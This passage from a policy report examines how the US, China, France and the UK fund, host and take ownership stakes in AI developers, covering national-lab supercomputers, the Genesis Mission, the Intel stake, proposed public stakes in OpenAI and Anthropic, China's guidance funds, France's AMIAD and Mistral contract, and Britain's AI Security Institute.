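OpenAI has expressed fewer reservations publicly. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, first bought into it in 2024 and was discussing investing more in the autumn of 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser, so it is hard to separate commercial financing from security interests. OpenAI has also agreed to help build a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, which gives the Emirati government physical control over the site as well as a financial interest in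 the company.

The American government can limit some of this influence. A federal committee reviews foreign investments that bring control of an American company or access to its sensitive technology, and the president can block them. A small stake with no vote, no board seat and no access to technical secrets usually falls outside those powers. The committee also can't remove the influence that a developer's largest investors have because it wants them to invest in the next funding round.

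## The US government as host and shareholder

The US government reviews foreign stakes in AI companies, and lately it has considered taking stakes of its own. Since August 2025 it has announced deals for shares, or rights to buy them, in about 40 companies. As of the start of December 2026, none was a leading AI developer, but President Trump has said that OpenAI and Anthropic might be next. The government already hosts both companies' models in its laboratories and on its secret networks.

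### Models in the nuclear laboratories

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network. The laboratory shares the machine with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two American nuclear weapons laboratories.

The laboratories supply the computer, the secure building and scientists with security clearances. OpenAI supplies the model, and Microsoft helped to install it. OpenAI said that its cleared researchers would review uses in nuclear security and advise on safety. Neither side published a price. Los Alamos controls who can log in, and OpenAI can't remotely switch off its model on a classified network. OpenAI still owns the model, but any limits on its use depend on the laboratories keeping to the agreement.

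Venado is too small to train a frontier model. It has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, each capable of about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. On Berg and Ho's assumptions of 100 days at 40% of top speed, the whole of Venado could carry out

2,560 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations.

That is less than half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, and about 2% of the largest training run known in July 2025.

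Government scientists also test models. In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Department of Energy agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal, began testing Claude for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It then worked with Anthropic on a program that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology. In early tests, the program was right about 96% of the time. Anthropic could not easily have done this alone, because much of the information needed to judge whether an answer is dangerous is classified.

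The department is planning larger machines. In October 2025 it announced that Nvidia and Oracle would build Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. An official said that under a similar deal with AMD, Nvidia's rival, the department would host the computers, the companies would pay for them, and both sides would share the computing power. By the same arithmetic as for Venado, Solstice could carry out about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in 100 days, roughly twice the largest training run known in mid-2025. A company with a big enough share of the machine could train a very large model there. No developer has yet announced a frontier model trained at a national laboratory.

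### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, directing the Department of Energy to join its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratory equipment into one platform and use it to train scientific models and AI agents. The order itself provided no money. Twenty-four organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, had agreed to take part by December.

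Both the government and the companies have since added money. In July 2026 the administration extended the mission to more than 15 agencies and announced a federal commitment of $5 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. On 8 October eleven companies pledged another $2.4 billion, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google.

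Here the companies are subsidising the government. OpenAI's pledge equals the ceiling of its DoD award and is about 100 times what the DoD had publicly committed to that award by March 2026. But The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* reports that the companies promised the $2.4 billion in computing credits and software, not cash, and that the White House did not say how long delivery would take, how agencies would divide the credits or how their value was calculated. A company that values credits at list price and provides them from spare capacity gives up much less than the headline figure.

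The companies may also benefit. Amazon's credits, for example, apply to agencies' existing contracts, and scientists who build a project on Amazon's cloud will probably need to keep paying to use it after the credits run out. Access to government data could be worth more than those later sales if developers are allowed to reuse the data in their commercial models. Trump's order left the department to write the rules on ownership, licensing and outsiders' access.

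So far the mission is paying more for science that uses AI than for frontier AI. In October the department gave $159 million to the 12 larger projects, which cover subjects such as fusion energy, quantum computing and chip design. They may well produce specialised models, such as one that predicts how plasma behaves in a fusion reactor, but these wouldn't compete with general-purpose systems like ChatGPT.

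### Federal land and cleared networks

The government is also offering land for data centres. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the DoD and the Department of Energy to find sites that AI companies could lease. Tenants would have to pay for construction and assess the national security risks of the models they developed there. Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and issued another to speed up permits.

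The Department of Energy then chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In October 2025 the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five of its bases. The Energy Department originally aimed to have data centres running by the end of 2027, so frontier training on these sites is still a plan. A future administration could restore Biden's condition in new leases without new legislation, but it would have trouble adding it to leases companies had already signed.

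American military and intelligence agencies run company models on networks approved for classified work, but many of the computers belong to Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle, which keep them in data centres cut off from the public internet. It can therefore be hard to say whether the agency or the cloud company is the host. The agency decides who may use the model and what information may leave. The model's developer may see nothing of what happens on the network, as the Anthropic case showed.

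Agencies have used these networks to run, test and adapt models that companies trained elsewhere. The DoD's proposed AI Arsenal, with its "strategic training core", could change that, but Congress has not funded it. For now, hosting gives the government a copy of a finished model and a good deal of privacy in using it, but little control over what the company trains next.

### In-Q-Tel

The CIA has invested in technology companies since 1999, when it founded In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit with its own board of trustees. The CIA and other national security agencies fund it. In-Q-Tel usually invests between $500,000 and $3 million in a young company, alongside private venture firms that put in much more.

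When In-Q-Tel invests in a company, part of the money typically pays for shares, or the right to buy them later, and the rest pays the company to adapt its product to an agency's needs. The company keeps the product and can sell it to anyone else. In-Q-Tel learns how the work is going and often sends a non-voting observer to board meetings. The best-known companies it has backed are Palantir and Keyhole, whose mapping software became Google Earth after Google bought the company.

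In-Q-Tel's published AI investments include Primer, whose software searches and summarises large collections of documents, and Lilt, which makes translation software. The published list is incomplete. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that more than 100 of In-Q-Tel's roughly 325 investments were secret, that it received at least $120 million a year, and that nearly half its trustees had financial ties to companies it had funded.

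In-Q-Tel has not announced a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, and its usual small investments would hardly work with either. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, $3 million would buy less than 0.0004% of the company. Like the Air Force's open awards, these investments matter most to young companies that need to show investors they have a government customer.

### Shares in Intel

The government invested far more in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it paid $8.9 billion for about 433 million new shares, or 9.9% of the company. About $5.7 billion of this came from grants that Intel had won under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 but not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the DoD. In effect, the administration asked for shares in return for money that the government had already promised.

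On paper, the deal gives the government very little control. The government has no board seat, as CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes, and no special right to information, according to Intel's announcement. It also agreed to vote as Intel's board recommends, with limited exceptions.

The events around the deal suggest that the government has more influence over Intel than the deal's terms do. According to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China, and announced the investment days later. Trump said that he had suggested the 10% stake to Tan, who agreed. Tan kept his job after agreeing, which gives him a reason to listen to the president.

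The investment has made a large paper profit. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reports that the shares were worth as much as $61 billion before a sell-off cut their value to roughly $41 billion in October 2026. That $20 billion fall is more than twice what the government paid. Malay Mail (2026) quotes Trump as saying in May that he "should have asked for more", and asking, "Do I get credit for it?"

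Many other deals followed. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give about $2 billion to IBM and eight other companies working on quantum computing in return for shares. But the government doesn't hold every stake it has announced. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes these investments, listed 41 companies in *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*. Only 15 of them had closed deals, while another 22 deals had been announced but not closed.

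The government can also get a veto without investing. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the administration obtained a "golden share", which lets the president block certain decisions, such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government block the release of new models or the sale of the company. It would give the government more say over research than owning 10% of the ordinary shares would, without giving it a financial reason to want a higher share price.

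### Proposals for stakes in AI developers

The idea of a public stake in AI developers came partly from the industry. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses and could pay the returns to American households. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) compares the proposal with Alaska's practice of paying residents a yearly dividend from oil money, which is long established. In June news outlets reported that Sam Altman had been discussing the idea with the administration for more than a year, and that OpenAI might donate the shares.

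By July the reported figure was 5%. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake...*, cites a Financial Times report that Altman wanted each leading AI company to give the government a stake of that size. A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation, and would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion it was seeking in the autumn. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) that Anthropic had not followed OpenAI's example.

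A 5% stake would give the government a claim on future profits but hardly any control. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and Anthropic's trust and founders control most of that company's votes. Unless OpenAI or Anthropic changed its charter, the government would have little more say than any other small shareholder.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, would go much further with his American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make certain AI companies hand over half their equity in a single transfer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a seven-member commission would oversee the fund, the government would get votes and board seats at the companies, and the public would receive payments as the fund grew. The report also warns that companies or their shareholders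 might challenge the law as unconstitutional. They would probably argue that it took their property without paying for it, while supporters would call it a tax.

Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts Trump's deals for stakes in private firms, which the companies agreed to, with President Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills, which the owners opposed and the Supreme Court found unlawful. Even with a company's consent, an agency may lack the power to buy its shares, and the Journal's analysts describe some of the deals as legally untested.

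In an interview with TIME on 28 September, Trump said that he would not nationalise the frontier laboratories, but he left open the possibility of taking a stake in them. When asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He gave no size, price or date. He also claimed that the Intel stake had made about $60 billion, but the most it can have made by then is about $52 billion, its peak value less what the government paid.

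The administration had announced no stake in a frontier developer by early December. The White House's account of its 3 December meeting with six AI companies, as relayed by CNA, covers auditors and board committees but not shares. Trump had meanwhile turned his attention to Nvidia, saying on 23 November that he would have "loved" a stake in it but worried about legal problems, including possible insider trading charges. CBS News relays a later report that he was still considering the idea.

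Congress could give such deals a firmer legal basis or restrict them. One section of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would let the DoD's Office of Strategic Capital buy stakes in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries until 2037, but the list does not include AI developers. Another section would require the DoD to give the defence committees the full terms of its past investments within 30 days. Sanders's bill has a somewhat better chance of a hearing once Democrats control both chambers in January. However, Trump could veto it, and most Democrats have not said they want the government to own half of OpenAI.

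### What the government gets from each arrangement

| Arrangement | Money | Votes | Right to information | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model on Venado | No published price | None | The laboratories know how they use the model | Over the laboratories' own use |
| Genesis Mission credits | $2.4 billion in credits and tools from companies | None | Depends on agreements with each partner | Over the projects that agencies run |
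| Data centres on federal land | Tenants pay to build | None | Only what the lease requires | Only what the lease allows |
| In-Q-Tel | Usually $0.5 million to $3 million | Few or none | Reports on paid work, often a board observer | Over the work it pays for |
| Intel | $8.9 billion from the government | 9.9%, normally cast as the board recommends | No special right | None |
| OpenAI's 5% idea | Donated shares worth $42.6 billion | Not settled | Not settled | Probably none |
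| Sanders's bill | Half of each company's equity, without payment | Yes, with the transferred shares | Through board seats | Through the board, if its directors prevailed |

These powers come with the arrangement itself. The government can also use export controls, procurement bans and other laws against a company in which it owns no stake.

### Public gains and conflicts of interest

The argument for a public stake is partly about fairness. Taxpayers funded much of the early research on AI, and they may pay for the damage if workers lose their jobs or a company needs a rescue. Lawfare grants that when the government takes a risk on a new technology, taxpayers have a fair claim to some of the profit. Shares would also gain value as the companies grow, unlike a fixed fee.

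A 5% stake in OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion, would come to about $125 for each of about 340 million Americans. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value a year, each person would get about $5 a year. A 50% stake would provide about $50 a year on the same terms, and a 50% stake in every large developer might provide a few times that. Alaska's dividend was $1,000 in 2025. AI companies would have to become far more valuable before a 5% stake could make up for a lost job.

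A government stake in a company is a bailout only if the government pays for the shares. Fortune (2026) argued in June that a stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars a year would be "a bailout in a blazer", but donated shares give the company no cash. They could still make a later rescue more likely, because officials would be protecting the public's own investment.

The conflict of interest is harder to avoid. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that owning shares would give the government a financial incentive to help AI companies grow. The government also decides which models to buy, has asked OpenAI to delay a release, and is designing the system for reporting accidents. If it had owned 5% of OpenAI when it moved against Anthropic in February 2026, it would have stood to profit from punishing OpenAI's rival, and outsiders could not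 have been sure that this had not influenced the decision.

$42.6 billion is too little, compared with a federal budget of about $7 trillion a year, to make a careful official ignore a dangerous model. The political incentive may be stronger than the financial one. A president who wants credit for Intel's share price might not welcome a safety test that halved the value of the public's AI shares. If the fund paid dividends to every household, voters would also have a small reason to oppose a pause.

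If the government took an equal stake in every leading developer, as Altman reportedly suggested, it would be less tempted to favour one over another, but this would not help newcomers. The American Action Forum, a conservative policy institute, says the federal government has never before taken direct stakes in an industry's most dominant firms, and warns that doing so could protect them from competition. A government that owned 5% of each large company would lose money whenever a start-up or a free model took away their customers.

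Inside information is another problem. Officials may see new models before their release, and they know about export decisions before the market does. If they bought or sold shares in a listed company such as Anthropic before the news was public, they could be trading on knowledge other investors lacked. A separate fund with no access to those officials could avoid this, but the US government has no such fund. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told the Journal that the government's portfolio had "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer".

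A president can still intervene in a company's affairs when the government owns no shares in it. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during a scandal, and the board said it did not intend to bring him back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, who reinstated Huang within days. The government owned no stake in Nvidia, but it decides which of the company's chips may go to China and takes a cut of some of those sales. Congressional Democrats have promised to investigate.

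Taxes could give the public a share of the gains with less conflict of interest. The federal government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, far more than a 5% shareholder could expect, and Congress could raise that rate for very large profits. The Treasury would still gain when AI companies did well, but it would tax OpenAI, Anthropic and any newcomer on the same terms, and no official would have shares to sell. The main drawback is timing, because a developer that spends everything it earns on the next model may owe little tax for years while its shares make its founders and investors rich.

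## State-backed AI development in China, France and the United Kingdom

In the United States, private money funds most frontier AI, and the government influences it by other means. A comparison with China, France and the United Kingdom helps to show whether this pattern holds elsewhere. Chinese officials have bought shares in technology companies for years, while American officials have only begun to discuss owning shares in AI developers. France has an AI agency inside its defence ministry, and the United Kingdom has a civilian institute that tests frontier models.

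### State money in China

Chinese governments, from national to city level, invest in technology largely through guidance funds. A government puts in part of the money and raises the rest from state-owned companies, banks and private investors. Fund managers then buy shares in companies that fit the government's plans. CSET's *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* concludes that the funds have many advantages over older kinds of industrial policy but are "no silver bullet". The headline sums are often fundraising targets. By early 2020 China's roughly 1,700 guidance funds had raised less than half of their combined target of 11 trillion yuan.

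In January 2025, China's industry and finance ministries set up a national AI fund. The fund totals 60.06 billion yuan, or about $8.2 billion, and part of the money comes from the third phase of the state's chip industry fund (Global Times, *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations*, 2025). An official said the fund would buy shares in early-stage projects (The Star, *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*, 2025). State media also mentioned AI infrastructure (Ma and Tan, *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*, 2025).

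China's economic planning agency announced a larger venture fund that March. The fund is supposed to raise $138 billion over 20 years from local governments and private firms, according to Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*. That averages about $7 billion a year, and AI is only one of the technologies the fund covers.

Chinese companies spend much more than this. In February 2025 Alibaba alone promised at least 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud computing and AI, more than six times the size of the national AI fund. DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, grew out of its founder's hedge fund, which financed it. State investors matter more to Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models. It raised money from investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu in March 2025, then sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January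 2026.

Some state-backed funds in China wrote contracts that made founders buy back the funds' shares if the company missed its targets, and sued founders who couldn't pay. In January 2025 the central government told officials to tolerate more investment losses, partly because such terms discourage people from starting companies.

### Small stakes with special rights

A Chinese state body can also buy a tiny stake whose special rights matter far more than its dividends, as with the American golden share in U.S. Steel. In 2021 a company owned by several state bodies, including a fund under the internet regulator, bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary that holds licences for its Chinese news and video services. The buyer could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. In 2023 another entity linked to the regulator took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary.

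Company records document these state-held stakes, but the stakes are in businesses that publish news and video. ByteDance also makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, so people reasonably suspect that the state-appointed director has influence beyond news and video. No public record shows such a director deciding how a company trains a model.

Chinese officials hardly need shares in AI companies to influence them. Since August 2023, companies, whoever owns them, have had to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before offering most chatbots to the public. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls the Chinese approach "state steering". It also lists data rules, government purchasing, access to computing and informal guidance as tools, and argues that a government with so many of them has little reason to seize a company.

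### Military-civil fusion and what the army buys

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of joining civilian and military technology, so that each can use the other's research, staff and factories. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work when the state asks. The policy and the law don't show what a particular AI company has handed over to the state, but American officials often conclude that anything a Chinese company builds is available to the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

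Procurement notices are better evidence of China's military AI funding. In a 2021 report, CSET researchers identified 343 contracts for AI equipment among about 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. They estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the DoD. In 2025, another CSET team examined 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, about three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of those companies had started since 2010. State-owned defence groups were still among the biggest winners.

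Both studies rely on notices that the PLA chose to publish, so they leave out secret purchases, which probably include the most important ones. The three-quarters figure is a share of suppliers, not of spending. A company that reports no state ownership may still have a guidance fund among its indirect shareholders. The notices also can't show whether the equipment worked, or how much AI was in something an officer had labelled "intelligent".

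Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek. The tenders don't prove that DeepSeek cooperated, because anyone can download its models. Researchers linked to the PLA had earlier adapted a model from Meta, whose licence banned military use. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, but the US government did not publish its evidence.

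The Cairo Review says there is no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in the country's military industry, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States. This is compatible with the procurement data if the army's private suppliers are mostly smaller companies that adapt existing models. But missing evidence means less in China, because no Chinese newspaper could sue for contracts as The Intercept did to get hundreds of pages of American ones.

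### Limits on people and foreign money

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported the same month that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports and that officials were screening the company's potential investors. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the government has published no such order. It acted publicly in January 2026, when the commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore.

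Travel limits would matter for control as well as secrecy, because leaving is one of the few ways a Chinese engineer can object. The Cairo Review describes a "paradox of control" in which Beijing can force a laboratory to cooperate but can't force it to stay at the frontier, because its best people might leave or spend their time writing reports for officials. Stricter travel limits would reduce the risk that they leave.

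Companies have few other ways to resist. A Chinese company can sue a government agency, but the Communist Party directs the courts, the legislature and the press. No Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused a military request, as Anthropic did. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies agreed, refused in private or were never asked.

### France's agency for defence AI

France's defence ministry set up an AI agency, AMIAD (Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense), on 1 May 2024. Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, who had worked at Google DeepMind, described the agency's work to the National Assembly's defence committee in January 2025. Theatrum Belli's *Audition du directeur de l'agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD)* (2025) is a transcript of that public hearing.

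AMIAD builds some tools itself, pays companies to build others and develops some jointly with partners, because the ministry's secret data can't circulate freely. It had already delivered a chatbot for the ministry's staff. Rondepierre said he would buy from industry when a company could offer the right quality, price and timing, and use his own engineers otherwise. He said the state needs its own capability for nuclear deterrence in any case. He also wants AMIAD to be able to continue alone if the free models it relies on become unavailable.

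The agency had 105 staff at the start of 2025. It planned to have 300 in 2026, 50 of them in research, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*. Rondepierre admitted that he can't match private-sector salaries and expects many of his experts to leave for companies.

France's defence ministry has promised about €2 billion for defence AI by 2030, but its procurement agency controls much of that. Mistral AI, France's leading developer of language models, raised almost as much, €1.7 billion, in one funding round in September 2025. Most of the money came from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and other private investors. The French public investment bank Bpifrance also took part, so the government has a small financial interest in Mistral, its defence ministry's main AI supplier.

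Under the Ministère des Armées' *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024), AMIAD can give outside laboratories computing power and access to operational data as well as money, and it publishes its own scientific work when security allows. In February 2026 it agreed to run a joint robotics laboratory with ENSTA, an engineering school, according to Theatrum Belli's *Ministère des Armées*.

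### The classified supercomputer

The ministry also has Asgard, a classified supercomputer at a fortified military site at Mont-Valérien, just outside Paris. Theatrum Belli's *Guerre des drones* reports that it went into service in September 2025. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* explains that it is meant to train and run models that must stay in a secure environment. The Ministère des Armées calls it the most powerful classified AI computer in Europe and says that companies will be able to use it as well as the armed forces.

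French officials can decide who uses Asgard, but they depend on foreign suppliers to build and replace it. The ministry bought it from the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms group Orange. Rondepierre told the committee that Nvidia has a near-monopoly on the chips and that France has to buy from it. He also said that retraining one large language model for defence would take up the whole machine. France therefore has little choice but to start from a model that a company has already trained when it needs the most general models.

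### What the ministry buys from Mistral

AMIAD signed a first memorandum with Mistral in March 2025, according to the Ministère des Armées. A larger framework agreement followed, setting the terms for later orders. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that the ministry formally awarded it on 16 December 2025 for three years and did not disclose its value. The agreement covers models, software and services for the armed forces and for public bodies attached to the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission. AMIAD oversees it, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026).

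Neither side has said how the forces will use the models. Army Recognition expects them to summarise reports, translate manuals and search maintenance records, but says this is its own inference. The cooperation also includes research, and Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists robotics and models that handle both images and text among the joint subjects.

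Mistral can install its models on a customer's own computers, and it offers some as free downloads. If the ministry runs the models on its own computers, Mistral probably can't see what soldiers ask or switch the models off, which was also Anthropic's position with the DoD. Mistral and the ministry have not published any usage restrictions, so outsiders can't tell whether France accepted limits that the DoD rejected.

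Rondepierre warned the committee against making Mistral too dependent on the ministry. Turning an AI company into a defence company would distract it from its original business, he said, which would be good for nobody. Mistral benefits from being able to tell other customers that the armed forces use its products. Howell and her colleagues suspected that the US Air Force's small awards helped companies in the same way.

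### Who can question French defence AI

AMIAD's director reports to the defence minister, who chairs the committee that sets the ministry's AI strategy. Under the same instruction, the agency builds AI products and can certify products for military use, and its director can sign defence contracts. These roles could conflict, because staff may be less strict when examining products the agency has built or bought. Rondepierre told deputies that his staff audit outside products for security and behaviour, and that he could show them the ethical checks on any system they asked about.

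In June 2026 France's defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), the declaration allows exceptional purchasing procedures permitted by European law and could cut some delays from months to weeks. It applies to AI built into systems that use or prevent force, so it may not cover an ordinary AI office assistant. Like "other transaction" agreements in the United States, it should make it easier for start-ups to sell to the military. It will probably also result in fewer public notices and give losing bidders fewer grounds for complaint.

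At the 2025 hearing, a Communist-led group in the French parliament asked why Artemis, a defence data programme run by Thales and Atos, had produced no concrete results. Rondepierre, who had designed it in 2015, admitted to starting too early. Several left-wing and centrist deputies asked about ethics or autonomous weapons. But many others wanted France to move faster, and a Senate report in 2026 also judged the country's efforts insufficient, so even an independent legislature can press the government to take fewer precautions.

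Secrecy limits oversight by French legislators, judges and journalists. Rondepierre twice declined to give details in public, though he offered to supply more later. Most French legislators have no automatic right to see classified material, unlike members of the relevant committees in the US Congress. A French judge who wants a secret document must ask the ministry to declassify it and cannot order its release. In 2023 police held the journalist Ariane Lavrilleux for 39 hours over articles about a secret French mission in Egypt. An investigating judge later decided not to charge her, but the arrest may still discourage other reporters.

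### Britain's civilian testing institute

The United Kingdom's best-known AI body, the AI Security Institute, is part of a civilian department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of a task force that received £100 million in 2023. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and try to get round the models' safeguards. The institute also funds outside research on keeping AI under human control.

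In February 2025, ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious security risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. They also set up a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse. The institute works with the defence ministry's scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, because much of the expertise on weapons and state hacking is secret.

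The institute publishes a good deal but holds back details that would help an attacker. It released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and published joint reports with its American counterpart on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which covered more than 30 models, the institute said that testers had found ways round the safeguards of every system they tried. The report mostly didn't name the models, so a customer couldn't use it to choose the safest one.

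The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so developers decide whether to give it access. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its public safety promises over the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said it had kept them. The parliamentarians could put public pressure on the company, but they couldn't force it to hand anything over. Because the institute depends on developers' goodwill, it also has some reason to be tactful when reporting its findings.

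### Public investment and computing in Britain

The Sovereign AI Unit, in the same department, invests in British AI. The government announced it in January 2025 and allocated it up to £500 million that June, less than the combined ceiling of the four DoD awards. James Wise, a venture capitalist, chairs it. One of its first commitments was £8 million for OpenBind, a project to produce data on how drugs attach to proteins. Such data could help many companies and laboratories, but few investors would pay to produce data they had to share.

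The unit can support young companies but can't pay for a leading general-purpose model. Google DeepMind, the country's strongest laboratory, belongs to an American company and doesn't need the unit's money. The government can, however, block foreign takeovers of British AI companies on national security grounds.

Public computing gives a fairer idea of what the civilian side of a government could build. Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, more than twice as many as Venado at Los Alamos. On the same assumptions as for Venado, it could do about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in 100 days. That is close to what OpenAI used for GPT-4, but only about 5% of the largest training run known in July 2025. Researchers across the country would also lose access to the machine for more than three months.

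A state can therefore fund serious technical work on frontier models without putting a defence ministry in charge. Britain funds testing, safety research and scientific data this way. It has not shown that a civilian department could build a frontier model, though the obstacle is a lack of money and computing power more than a lack of military leadership. The security services also remain involved under civilian control. The Freedom of Information Act covers the institute's department but exempts information that came from GCHQ, so the public can't judge how much the agencies influence what the institute tests.

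### The three countries on the same points

| | China | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for leading models | Mostly companies and private investors, with state funds at some developers | Mostly Mistral's private investors | Mostly Google, which owns DeepMind |
| What the state pays for | Shares, computing, military purchases | Defence tools, a classified computer, Mistral's services | Testing, safety research, public computers, young companies |
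| Who decides on the state's part | Party leaders, ministries and local governments | The defence minister, through AMIAD | The technology secretary |
| What is secret | Many military purchases and most instructions to companies | Contract terms, military data and uses | Intelligence work, hazardous details and many test results by model |
| Who can object | Companies and staff, mostly in private | Parliament, courts and press, with little access to secrets | Parliament, courts and press, with little access to secrets |

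Private money pays for most of the leading models in all three countries, as in the United States. The closest comparison between China and Britain is between their state investment funds, China's national AI fund and Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, which both put public money into young companies. A British founder who thought officials were abusing their stake could go to a newspaper, a member of Parliament or a judge, none of whom answers to those officials. In China, the Communist Party controls the press, the legislature and the courts as well as the officials. These institutions explain the difference in founders' protection much better than the source of the money does.

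Those institutions explain less of the difference between France and Britain, where they are broadly alike. The British institute publishes test results, while the French ministry hasn't even published the price of its agreement with Mistral. This difference probably comes partly from having a defence ministry in charge and partly from the work itself, since a civilian agency that wrote targeting software would also keep it secret. Britain's defence ministry is more like the French one than like the institute. In December 2025 it gave Palantir a contract worth about £240 million without a competition.

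Independent institutions also don't stop a government from pressuring a developer. The harshest known punishment of an AI company for refusing military terms took place in the United States, and the courts undid only part of it. There is no comparable public record of a Chinese company being punished this way, though it may have happened.
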